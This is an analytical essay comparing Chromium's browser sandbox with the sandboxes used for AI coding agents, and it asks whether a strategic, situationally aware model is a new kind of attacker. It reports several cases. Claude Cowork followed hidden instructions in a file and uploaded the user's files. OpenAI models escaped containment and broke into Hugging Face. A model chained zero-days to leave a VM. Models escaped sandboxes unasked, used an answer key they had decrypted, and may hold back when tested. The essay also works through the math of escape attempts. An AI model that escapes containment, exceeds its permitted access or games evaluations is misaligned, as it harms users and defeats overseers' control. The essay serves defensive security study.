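# How a situationally aware AI model differs from exploit code inside a sandbox

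## What a browser sandbox assumes, and how coding agents came to use the same design

A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. Without one, a program on an ordinary computer can do nearly everything the person who started it can, such as read their documents, install other software and send data to any address on the internet. Chrome has had a sandbox since its first release in 2008, because a browser runs code written by strangers every time it opens a page. Sandboxes are now also used for coding agents, which are AI models connected to a programmer's computer so that they can read code, edit files and run commands.

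Browser engineers designed their sandboxes with exploit code in mind, which an attacker writes in advance to take advantage of a flaw. A coding agent's sandbox runs commands chosen by a model. The model can reason about where it is, try something else when a command fails, and behave differently in the next session. How much these abilities matter depends first on what engineers built the sandbox to withstand.

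### Two processes and a checkpoint

Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Earlier browsers mostly ran as one program with all of the user's rights, so a flaw in the image-decoding code, for example, could give an attacker control of the user's whole account. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes a browser split in two. The renderer process parses a web page, runs its scripts and produces an image of the result. It does most of the complicated, error-prone work on untrusted data, and it has very few privileges. The browser process has the user's full rights. It manages windows, cookies, saved passwords, the disk and the network, and acts for the renderer on request.

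The operating system enforces the split. On Windows, every process carries a security token, a record that Windows checks when the process tries to open a file or another protected object. Chromium restricts the renderer's token so heavily that almost every such check fails. On macOS, Chromium uses Seatbelt, a system facility that lets a process confine itself under a written policy. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* gives the rule that a policy should deny everything and then list the exceptions. When a process should have only supervised access to a resource, it must request that access from the browser process at run time.

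This leaves messages to the browser process as the renderer's only legitimate way to affect the rest of the machine, and the browser process checks them. For example, if a renderer could choose which files to upload, an attacker who controlled it could upload any file on the disk. The browser process therefore displays the file picker itself, records what the user selected, and permits that renderer to upload only those files. Downloads go to one designated directory, and keystrokes reach a renderer only while its page has the focus. The browser process fetches a site's icon but has a renderer decode it and return a plain bitmap, so that a flaw in the decoder cannot compromise the privileged browser process.

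### The attacker in the threat model

A threat model lists what an attacker can do and what the attacker wants. Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who owns a web domain with a valid certificate (which they priced at about $5), can get the user to visit it, and can exploit an unpatched browser flaw to run arbitrary code. Such a flaw may be a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when an attacker exploits it. The design therefore assumes that the renderer will be compromised.

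The design aims to stop this attacker from installing malicious software that survives the closing of the browser, recording what the user types into other programs, and reading sensitive files. The paper also checks the design against a year of disclosed browser flaws. The design left a good deal out of scope. In 2008, an attacker who controlled a renderer could still act on behalf of any website, including by taking its cookies, and could send requests to servers behind a company's firewall. Blocking that would have broken ordinary pages, such as those that show images from other sites.

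Chromium's developers have since extended the protection to websites. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes an attacker can already execute arbitrary native code inside the renderer's sandbox and forge messages to more privileged parts of the browser. The main defence is Site Isolation, which puts different sites into different renderer processes so that the browser process can check a message against the site its renderer belongs to. A renderer locked to one site should not be able to obtain another site's cookies or passwords, and the browser process kills a renderer that reports showing an address it isn't allowed to show. The document also lists gaps in this protection. On Android only some sites get their own process, and Chromium does not yet prevent forged user gestures, such as fake clicks that open pop-up windows.

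The sandbox also depends on the system beneath it. According to Chromium's design document for Windows, the sandbox protects a computer only if its security settings are configured correctly and it isn't already infected with malware. Barth and colleagues gave the example of USB sticks, which often used a file system with no access controls, so a compromised renderer could read and write whatever was on them.

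### One exploit, in outline

Suppose a user opens a malicious page. Data in the page triggers a memory error in the renderer, and the error passes control to code that the attacker prepared beforehand. That code can do only what the renderer can do. If it tries to open a document on the disk, the operating system blocks it. It can send messages to the browser process, but the browser process checks them. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs a second bug, either in the operating system or in the privileged code that handles the renderer's messages.

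In *The Chromium Chronicle #5*, Ade (2019) reminds Chrome engineers that the browser process has no sandbox of its own, so a flaw there can expose the whole device. Ade tells them to assume that all other processes "are already compromised and out to trick you". For years the browser process also ran the code that handles network protocols, which Ade says led to some critical vulnerabilities.

Barth and colleagues describe a real case in which the browser process blocked some malicious requests but not others. After building the sandbox, they learned of a flaw in the renderer's XML parser that let a malicious document make the parser fetch content from an address of the attacker's choosing. The renderer passed these requests on without checking them. The browser process served requests for web addresses, so the attacker could read content from other sites, but it refused requests for files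 on the user's disk. The designers had written the check that blocked those requests before they knew of the flaw. This is a single case, reported by the designers themselves, and the flaw did not let anyone run arbitrary code.

An exploit of this kind is static, meaning that its author fixed its steps and conditions before it ran. It may contain branches, such as stopping if the browser version is wrong, but only for situations the author foresaw. If Google has since patched the second bug, the code fails at that step. The author may well find another way in, but will need time to do so and will have to write a new version of the exploit.

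### How a coding agent works

In a coding agent, the model itself runs nothing on the user's machine. A program on that machine, called the harness, passes messages between the user and the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness sends the request to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the README. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one user request can involve hundreds of commands.

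Those commands would normally run with the user's full rights. When Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, it addressed this by requiring the user to approve every file edit, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users paid less attention the more prompts they saw, and the company added an operating-system sandbox so that routine commands could run without a prompt. OpenAI had a similar problem on Windows, where Codex at first had no sandbox. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users there had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting the agent do anything.

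Both companies used facilities that the operating system already offered. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, as Chromium does. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the system. *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) adds one permission to Codex's Seatbelt policy under the comment "Added on top of Chrome profile", which strongly suggests that the policy began as Chrome's. Some developers would go further and put the agent inside the browser. Simon Willison describes a demonstration, Co-do, whose developer reasoned that browser makers have spent thirty years learning to run hostile code from anywhere on the web.

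The two products have similar limits. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the disk, write only in the project's folder and a few other places, and connect to the network only with permission. These limits also apply to every process the command starts. Some files inside the project folder, including the agent's own settings, stay read-only because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. Claude Code has its own version of the browser process for controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation for the product, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed ones.

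OpenAI had to assemble the Windows version by hand. Wiesen and colleagues successfully restricted file writes with a token that makes Windows check both whether the user may write to a file and whether a special identity created for the sandbox may. To restrict network access, their prototype set variables that directed common tools to a dead end, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. They therefore redesigned the sandbox to enforce the restriction by running commands under a separate Windows user account that the firewall cuts off from the network.

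A sandbox differs from a permission mode, the setting that determines which actions an agent can take freely, which need approval and which are blocked. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox as the technical boundary and the approval policy as what determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code's sandbox has to be switched on by the user and covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead.

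### Where the likeness ends

A browser attacker has to exploit a vulnerability before they can run code, but a coding agent can run code from the first command because that is what people use it for. The first half of the exploit outlined above is therefore unnecessary, and the sandbox boundary is the only remaining barrier.

The boundary is also looser, for the same reason. Chromium can deny the renderer nearly everything because rendering a page is a narrow job, but a coding agent needs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else a project requires. Wiesen considered AppContainer, a strong Windows sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance, and rejected it as too narrow for an agent that has to work like a developer. These broader needs leave files more exposed. Barth and colleagues listed file theft among the three things their sandbox must prevent, but a sandboxed command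 in Claude Code can by default read most of the computer's files, including those that hold passwords and access keys. Unless the user blocks access to those files, the main protection against an outsider getting them is the control on outbound network traffic.

The sandbox on the laptop confines the commands that the harness runs on the model's behalf. It does not confine the model, which usually runs in its developer's data centre. A sandbox escape in this setting means that a command reaches a file, network or system function that the sandbox should have blocked, while the model stays where it is. By design, the harness sends the output of every command back to the model, which can then reason outside the sandbox about everything the commands print, including error messages. Exploit code running in a renderer has nothing outside the sandbox to reason about its output unless its author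 builds it.

### Terms for what a model knows and does

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people are using it. Some of this knowledge comes directly from the harness. Bolin shows that Codex opens each conversation with a message describing the sandbox, including which folders are writable, whether there is network access and when to ask the user for permission. If the user changes these settings during the conversation, the harness sends the model the new rules. A product can also withhold this knowledge. In the first design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one), and Anthropic says Claude had no awareness of being in a sandbox.

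Evaluation awareness is a narrower term for a model's belief, stated or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked out, without being prompted to, which benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to decrypt the answer key. A model that believes it is being tested could also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. If testers tell a model to break out of a container and it succeeds in six runs out of ten, they have measured a capability. Propensity is how often the model does such a thing unasked. Anthropic says its models have on occasion "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, which is evidence of propensity because no user had requested an escape. The company gives no count, so readers can infer only that the rate is above zero.

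A strategic model is one that chooses its actions by reasoning about its goal, its surroundings and how others are likely to respond. Chromium's threat model assumes that the attacker can run any code inside the renderer, and does not specify who or what chooses that code. There are three views on whether it matters to the sandbox if the code is chosen by a strategic model that knows where it is. One is that it matters very little, because the operating system applies the same checks to every command. Another is that the model is a new kind of attacker, able to find routes that no prepared script contains. The third is that the question leaves out half of the risk, which is whether the model would try to cross the boundary at all.

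## The case that a well-built sandbox holds whatever is inside it

A sandbox sets the same limits for a test suite, a static exploit and a command that a model composed after an hour of reasoning. People who think a strategic model changes little argue that, if those limits are right, the model's intentions, patience and intelligence cannot let it do more than the sandbox's policy permits.

### The argument from all programs

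Suppose a sandbox lets commands read and write files in one project folder and do nothing else, and a password file lies outside that folder. No allowed action can open the password file or change the sandbox's rules, so whatever is inside still can't open the file after a million actions. A model that has worked out that it is in a sandbox, and who built it, still has only those actions to choose from.

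The general version starts with the machine's starting state, the set of actions that the policy allows, and a set of forbidden states, such as any state in which the occupant has the password. The guarantee is that no sequence of allowed actions, of any length, leads from the starting state to a forbidden one, however the machine responds along the way. A strategy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything the occupant has seen so far, and whatever it picks is an allowed action. Every run of a strategy, even one that chooses at random, therefore produces a sequence that the guarantee covers, so no strategy reaches a forbidden state. Engineers can prove this guarantee without listing the sequences by finding a property that is true in the starting state, false in every forbidden state, and preserved by every allowed action.

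*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Its proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body. Because the empty body leaves the AI's behavior unspecified, the proof has to cover every action the AI could request. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the model's training or capability, or on whether it shares its developer's goals.

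Defences that work on the model itself only make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports results for prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material that a model reads. In one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Persistence helps an attacker get past this kind of defence, but it would not help against a true guarantee.

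By the same argument, a model that escapes must have used a sequence of actions the sandbox allowed. A static exploit containing the same steps would also have worked, provided the machine responded in the same way. The model's contribution was to find a hole that already existed.

### Adaptive attackers before AI

Exploit code can change during an attack if its author keeps updating it. Renderers have to load data from websites, including an attacker's, so code running in a compromised renderer can send back what it finds and collect new instructions from a skilled person. Chromium's threat model allows for this, since it puts no limit on the code that an attacker runs in the renderer. The defences work without having to detect lies. When a renderer requests a saved password, for example, the browser process uses its own record of the page's address to decide which password to release, so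 a more convincing lie about the address doesn't help the attacker.

Anthropic points out that, long before AI agents existed, well-resourced attackers were testing two of the components it now uses to contain coding agents.

This shows that adaptation is not new, but the amount of it could still change. After its own models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention.

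### Which layers held at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude across three products. Its account, the most detailed public record for this view, includes three standard components. A hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host computer. gVisor, a tool developed at Google, intercepts a program's requests to the operating system before they reach the real kernel, the core of that system. Seccomp, a Linux feature, blocks selected requests altogether.

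Claude's chat product runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Cowork, the office agent, ran its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still apply if Claude gained full control inside the virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have all been dependable. The component that failed was a proxy the company had written itself.

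The proxy checked the destination of Cowork's outgoing traffic against a list of approved domains. The list had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the list. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security firm PromptArmor with finding the problem.

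Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", which is true in the narrow sense that it enforced its policy as written. The designers wanted to keep files from leaving, but the policy only restricted traffic to certain addresses, and this did not guarantee that files would stay inside. Anthropic had thought of the list of addresses as a filter on destinations, and now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. To fix the flaw, the company added a proxy that lets a request through to its interface only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, on the company's servers, a Cowork request looks like any other customer's.

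A second home-made filter, in Claude Code, also failed. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that a flaw in how the filter parsed hostnames could let a connection through to an attacker's server. Researchers dated the flaw to the network sandbox's general release in October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in March 2026. Both cases fit Anthropic's conclusion that the weakest layer is usually the one you built yourself. However, the record is short and comes mostly from Anthropic. It includes only failures that somebody noticed, and a hypervisor may have flaws that nobody has found yet.

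In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. Hard boundaries, such as blocking the outgoing connection or putting the credentials out of Claude's reach, would have prevented the leak however Claude interpreted the request.

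### The 2026 incidents as construction failures

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. Several security specialists, including Horatau (2026) in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, see this as an operational security failure. Each test ran in its own container, but every container could reach one shared service that fetched software packages from the internet. The agents could both read from and write to that service, and many used the same login. Horatau contrasts this with browsers, whose designers expect the sandbox to fail eventually and add further barriers behind it.

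In the formal argument, a guarantee about one container covers the actions of one occupant. Once several occupants can write to the same service, the set of allowed actions must include everything they all do and anything the service will do on request.

The Stack reached a similar view from OpenAI's first disclosures, concluding that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. On July 1, before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI engineer had given a public talk on isolating agents in stripped-down virtual machines. The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately opened to them. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, told the publication that this access was unnecessary, because someone outside could have fetched the packages and left them in a read-only location.

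OpenAI's later technical report complicates The Stack's version. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the package service was not the only layer that failed. Horatau wrote after that report appeared and takes this into account, so his reading is more reliable, but it still explains only how the agents got out. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that attacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. He also held OpenAI responsible for containing what it builds, and the two judgements are compatible.

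### Where the guarantee stops

The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to satisfy. *Containment Verification* covers only actions that pass through the interface it models. Its guarantee excludes bugs in the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware, and it notes that engineers audit those layers rather than prove them correct. For the sandboxes that coding agents use today, "no sequence of allowed actions gets out" is a design goal with a good track record.

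Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test that shows how far a track record can be trusted. An engineer at the security firm told an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of an ordinary Linux virtual machine and read a file on the host. The model first exploited a recently disclosed kernel flaw, which crashed the host. The engineer updated the kernel, and the model got out by combining two known flaws in a networking library. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. After about twelve hours, the model got out again by chaining three zero-days with a flaw whose fix had not yet reached that version of Linux. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, though the first attempt never reached the file.

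This was one engineer's machine, running an older Linux release that receives some fixes late. The last escape is still hard to dismiss, because it relied mainly on zero-days. These escapes don't refute the formal argument, since every bug departed from the intended policy. But they do make it harder to infer from attackers' past failures that the sandbox will hold, because those failures are evidence only about attackers who search no harder than the past ones did.

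Proof can replace the track record, but it takes a lot of work. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes the first operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000–12,000 lines. The first proof covered 8,500 lines and took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. Further proofs show that the kernel can keep processes from reading or altering one another's data, and that the compiled program matches the source code.

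Even these proofs leave gaps. They assume that the hardware behaves as documented, and currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. They do not rule out timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that work on ruling out these channels relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Heiser also notes that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Anthropic's list of approved domains failed for that reason.

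A sandbox's actual configuration can also differ from the one its designers describe. In May, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine could see only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. In July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control inside the virtual machine, and then read files across the whole Mac. They did not need to break the hypervisor, because the configuration already shared the Mac's disk with the virtual machine. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that several unrelated changes made over weeks can undo a guarantee, so it plans to have AI agents attack its systems regularly to check that the guarantees still hold.

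Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent harm that its policy permits. An agent allowed to edit a project can delete the user's work or add a flaw to the code, which people may later run on machines with no sandbox.

### Shrinking the policy and the trusted code

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still argue that each gap has an engineering solution. Developers can remove permissions that allow harm, and they can reduce the amount of trusted code if it has bugs. Neither step requires knowing what the model inside wants. Anthropic gives the example of keeping credentials outside the sandbox, so that nobody can steal them from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker.

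The virtual machine test supports this reply as well as the objection. The model found a memory flaw in code that draws the screen, but could not use it because the engineer had run the machine without a display. A second route, through the host's print server, failed because a separate Linux access control blocked that server from accessing the files the model needed. Trail of Bits also tested the model on Firecracker, virtual machine software built to expose as little code as possible. The model crashed the host but did not escape, though the firm says it might have with more time.

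Smaller systems are also much easier to prove correct. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so halving the specification cuts the work to about a quarter. In an operating system built on seL4, the driver for one network chip takes 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, predicts that AI coding agents will reduce this effort further, which could make proofs practical for infrastructure where they previously weren't.

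The reply works best for narrow jobs, but a coding agent's job is broad, so it has to keep some risky permissions. The sandbox then cannot distinguish a useful upload from a theft when both go to the same approved place with the same valid credentials. Isolation can also interfere with monitoring. Anthropic's business customers found that the virtual machine that contained Cowork also prevented their security software from monitoring what happened inside.

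Neither company relies on the boundary alone. Anthropic's rule is to design the containment first and then shape the model's behaviour within it. After July, OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code and put two independent layers of network control around them. It also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and changed how it trains its models.

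## The case that a reasoning occupant is a different kind of attacker

People who think a strategic model changes the problem mostly accept that a sandbox without holes would contain it. Their argument is about real sandboxes, which have holes nobody has found yet. A static exploit gets out only if one particular hole is there, while a model can keep looking for others. The same sandbox could therefore be safe enough against the exploit but not against the model.

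### Containment theory before coding agents

This idea predates coding agents. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which expanded on a 2016 version, is about how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reviewed the sandboxing tools then available, including Chrome's, and found that none had been designed to contain an AGI.

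Babcock and colleagues based their threat model on a thesis about "basic AI drives". The thesis holds that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and improves itself, so an advanced AI would tend to pursue these things whatever goal its developers had set. They inferred that an unsafe AGI would probably try to falsify its tests, hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, and avoid attention until it was confident that people could no longer control it. A browser attacker may also want to stay hidden, but has no reason to fake a test result. The thesis was a conjecture, and Babcock and colleagues allowed that it might be false, but they thought it would still be useful as a worst case.

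They also searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtual machine product they looked at had had critical flaws in the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws within human reach, but saw no reason to expect these products ever to hold something smarter than people. They classed software sandboxes as "light containment", which might be enough for weaker systems, and wanted several dissimilar layers so that one bug would not defeat the whole container. Even then, they regarded containment as a temporary measure for testing a system until its developers had made it safe without a container.

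*AI safety mindset*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares AI safety with security engineering. Security engineers expect an intelligent opponent to look for any flaw in a defence. Safety researchers face a similar problem because an AI system may find clever, unforeseen ways to pursue its goal, even if it isn't hostile.

### An exploit and a model in the same sandbox

Suppose a sandbox is meant to keep its occupant from reading a password file. The administrator has fixed a kernel flaw but has mistakenly shared the folder that contains the file with the sandbox. An attacker runs an exploit for that flaw and, separately, tells a model to get the file.

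Exploit code written for one kernel flaw stops if that flaw doesn't work, but a model can read the error message, check what else it can reach, and find another way out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of adaptation. The researchers told models to escape from deliberately weakened containers, but not which weakness was present. During development, models got out by four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw in a machine built to test a different flaw. A script written for the intended weakness would have missed these routes.

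Willison recounts a longer example from one of Anthropic's security tests, in which Claude was told that everything was simulated but had real internet access by mistake. Claude set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Claude couldn't find a free phone number and failed several times to get money for one, then went back and found a free email provider that worked. A programmer could have scripted the successful route, but only after learning that the others would fail.

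Time also matters. Suppose the administrator shares the extra folder only on Thursday. An exploit that ran on Monday has already failed, and if its author set it to retry daily, it will keep trying the same kernel flaw. A model that works on the project all week can come across the folder on Thursday. It starts each session with only what the harness provides, so it needs a way to carry over what it has learned. A note in the project folder would be enough, since files there outlast a session.

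Babcock and colleagues expected this problem. They suggested preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and adding alarms so that it could not build up progress towards an escape. After the July incident, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, similarly argued that OpenAI had relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long task can create new risks as it goes on, so Alabi would reassess the model whenever its abilities or tools change.

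A model might also choose when to act. Suppose some copies of the sandbox are tests, in which the password file is a decoy that sets off an alarm when opened. The exploit opens the file wherever it finds it. A model might infer from the rest of the machine that nobody really works there, and leave the file alone. The testers would then record a pass, even though the extra folder is still there. A static exploit behaves the same way in a test and in real use if the two machines match on everything its author told it to check. Whether a model would hold back depends on its propensities as well as its capabilities.

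The last claimed difference is that a model can reason about the sandbox's design. An exploit contains only what its author knew when writing it. A model may have learned from the product's documentation how administrators share folders with the sandbox, and so know to look for a folder that should not be there. For Codex, it could also read the source code. Exploit writers read documentation and source code too, but a model can apply what it learned during the attack, using the machine's latest error messages.

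Babcock and colleagues proposed keeping such material from an AI, including manuals for the software and hardware it runs on. They thought this would be more practical than secrecy usually is in computer security, because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. This doesn't hold for a coding agent, because its users need it to understand operating systems and its harness may give it the sandbox's rules. They also warned that an AI able to run experiments might work out its surroundings without manuals, and most of a coding agent's work is running commands to see what happens.

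### What many attempts are worth

Let *p* be the probability that a given weakness is present in a sandbox. A static exploit needs one specific weakness, so it succeeds with probability *p*. A model that can try *k* different weaknesses fails only if all of them are absent. If the weaknesses are independent, the probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the model succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

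If each attempt has a probability *p* of 2% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of twenty different attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. For a hundred attempts, it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

In a sandbox with no holes, *p* is zero and so is the result. People who trust well-built sandboxes therefore disagree with this argument over whether anyone can get *p* to zero, or close enough that a determined search still fails. Schneier (2026) doubts that an ordinary virtual machine comes close. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, he writes "It won't work" and quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion from its escapes that such a machine has too much attack surface, meaning too much code that the occupant can reach and attack. In the formula, each exposed feature adds to the weaknesses that a model can try.

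The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, draws a different lesson from the July incident. He thinks a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with the right harness, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, the escape was mainly due to a high *p*, because even a modest attacker needs few attempts when weaknesses are common.

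Assuming that weaknesses are independent favours the attacker, because in practice they tend to occur together. An administrator who patches promptly removes many at once, and one who leaves default passwords in place has probably neglected other things. Suppose nine sandboxes in ten have none of the weaknesses, and in the tenth each is present with probability 20%. Each weakness is still present in 2% of sandboxes overall, so a static exploit succeeds as often as before. But a model can escape from at most one sandbox in ten, however many weaknesses it tries.

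The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Babcock and colleagues wanted intrusion alarms so that failed attempts would have them. Suppose the weaknesses are independent again, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the run. Each attempt then has a 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 probability of failing without ending the run, and the model's total chance of success cannot exceed 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.882), about 17%, however many weaknesses it tries.

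| Weaknesses tried | Independent | Concentrated in one sandbox in ten | Independent, with a 10% chance that each failure ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 17% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for the sandboxes that coding agents use. They suggest that a good alarm can matter as much as a stronger sandbox, provided somebody responds to it.

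Adding a second independent layer cuts a model's chance of success by a smaller factor than a static exploit's. A static exploit with one prepared flaw for each layer succeeds 0.04% of the time, down from 2% with a single layer. For a model that can try a hundred weaknesses in each layer, the success rate falls from 87% to about 75%. With only twenty to try in each, it falls from 33% to 11%, so layers are most valuable when each exposes little code.

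The model must also be able to exploit the weakness. If it can exploit only half of the weaknesses present, *p* is effectively 1%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%.

The formula doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. A criminal who packs a hundred exploits into one program gets the same 87%. With a model, nobody has to write the list of exploits beforehand, and the list can include weaknesses nobody has catalogued.

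### Malware that waits

Security engineers have a good reply to part of this case, which is that malware has long been able to wait for certain conditions before acting. Some malware checks for signs that an analyst is studying it and does nothing if it finds them. Other malware stays dormant until a date set by its author. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes malicious code that steals a developer's access token and wipes the victim's home directory if the token is revoked.

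Static code can also hide its purpose from an AI agent. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by security researchers at Invariant Labs. They built a tool for AI assistants that appeared to offer a random fact each day, and installed it next to a genuine WhatsApp tool. After a delay, the tool changed its own description to text that led the assistant to send the user's message history to an attacker's phone number. Ordinary code produced the delay, and the assistant only followed the instructions.

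Waiting and discriminating are therefore not new. The remaining difference is that someone has to write static malware's conditions in advance. Miasma's code reacts to a revoked token because somebody thought of that case, but a model can infer a condition that nobody wrote down. In the password file example, the model might read in the project's notes that a security review ends on Friday and conclude that the following week would be a better time to act.

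An analyst who obtains a copy of static malware can look in the code for the conditions that trigger it, set a test machine's clock to the trigger date and see what happens. A model has no list of trigger conditions to find, and the conditions it settles on may depend on what it has read that day. But every command a model issues passes through the harness, which can record it or refuse to run it, an advantage defenders lack with malware.

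How much the remaining difference matters depends on how often the outcome turns on a condition the exploit's author didn't foresee. A competent author can list common conditions in advance, such as a date or a known analysis tool. The objection also does little to weaken the rest of the case, because a program that can stay dormant for a month still can't devise a new attack when its only one fails.

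### Compared with a person at the keyboard

A skilled person with a live connection into the sandbox can change plans after a failure, come back next week, suspect a trap and study the source code. Browser engineers already plan for such an intruder, so a model that was merely as flexible as a human would not need a new threat model. But a coding agent differs from a human intruder in four ways.

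The first difference is the access each attacker starts with. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in from breaking out. A human intruder usually has to do both, but a coding agent's ability to run code is "granted by design", as Marchand and colleagues put it. Agents are also being given more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access was now routine.

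The agent also has legitimate authority to run commands, install software and send data, since its user expects these actions as part of its task, whereas an intruder has no authority to do any of them. A sandbox limits only what an agent can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes this from what the agent may do with a resource once it has access. In CoSAI's example, an agent handling gym reservations had permissions that limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change.

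A dishonest employee also has access and authority, so these two features distinguish the agent from an outside intruder but not from an insider. Security teams have long planned for insiders, for example by requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action.

That remedy works less well when the second person is a copy of the first. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, count hundreds of OpenAI agents in the July incident. Copies of one model share its dispositions, so if one is inclined to get round a rule, another in the same position probably is too. Rare behaviour also happens regularly when there are enough runs. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests, it found that Claude attacked real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about forty cases. The rate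 doesn't carry over to ordinary programming, because the tests asked Claude to attack things.

Shared dispositions help the defence in some ways. A hundred copies that all try the same weakness have made only one distinct attempt, so *k* grows more slowly than the number of copies. A company can also test the model against its own sandbox before deploying it, which it cannot do with a human attacker. If the company then corrects a bad habit in training, every copy of the new version has the correction.

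Finally, a model's attempts are cheap. Many of the runs by Marchand and colleagues cost about $1 each, and the models succeeded more often when given more computing. A human expert's time costs far more, and a human intruder risks prison. Human attackers still have some advantages, such as money, accomplices and a phone number, and Claude's trouble getting an email address shows how much an ordinary obstacle can slow a model.

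### Agents that influence one another

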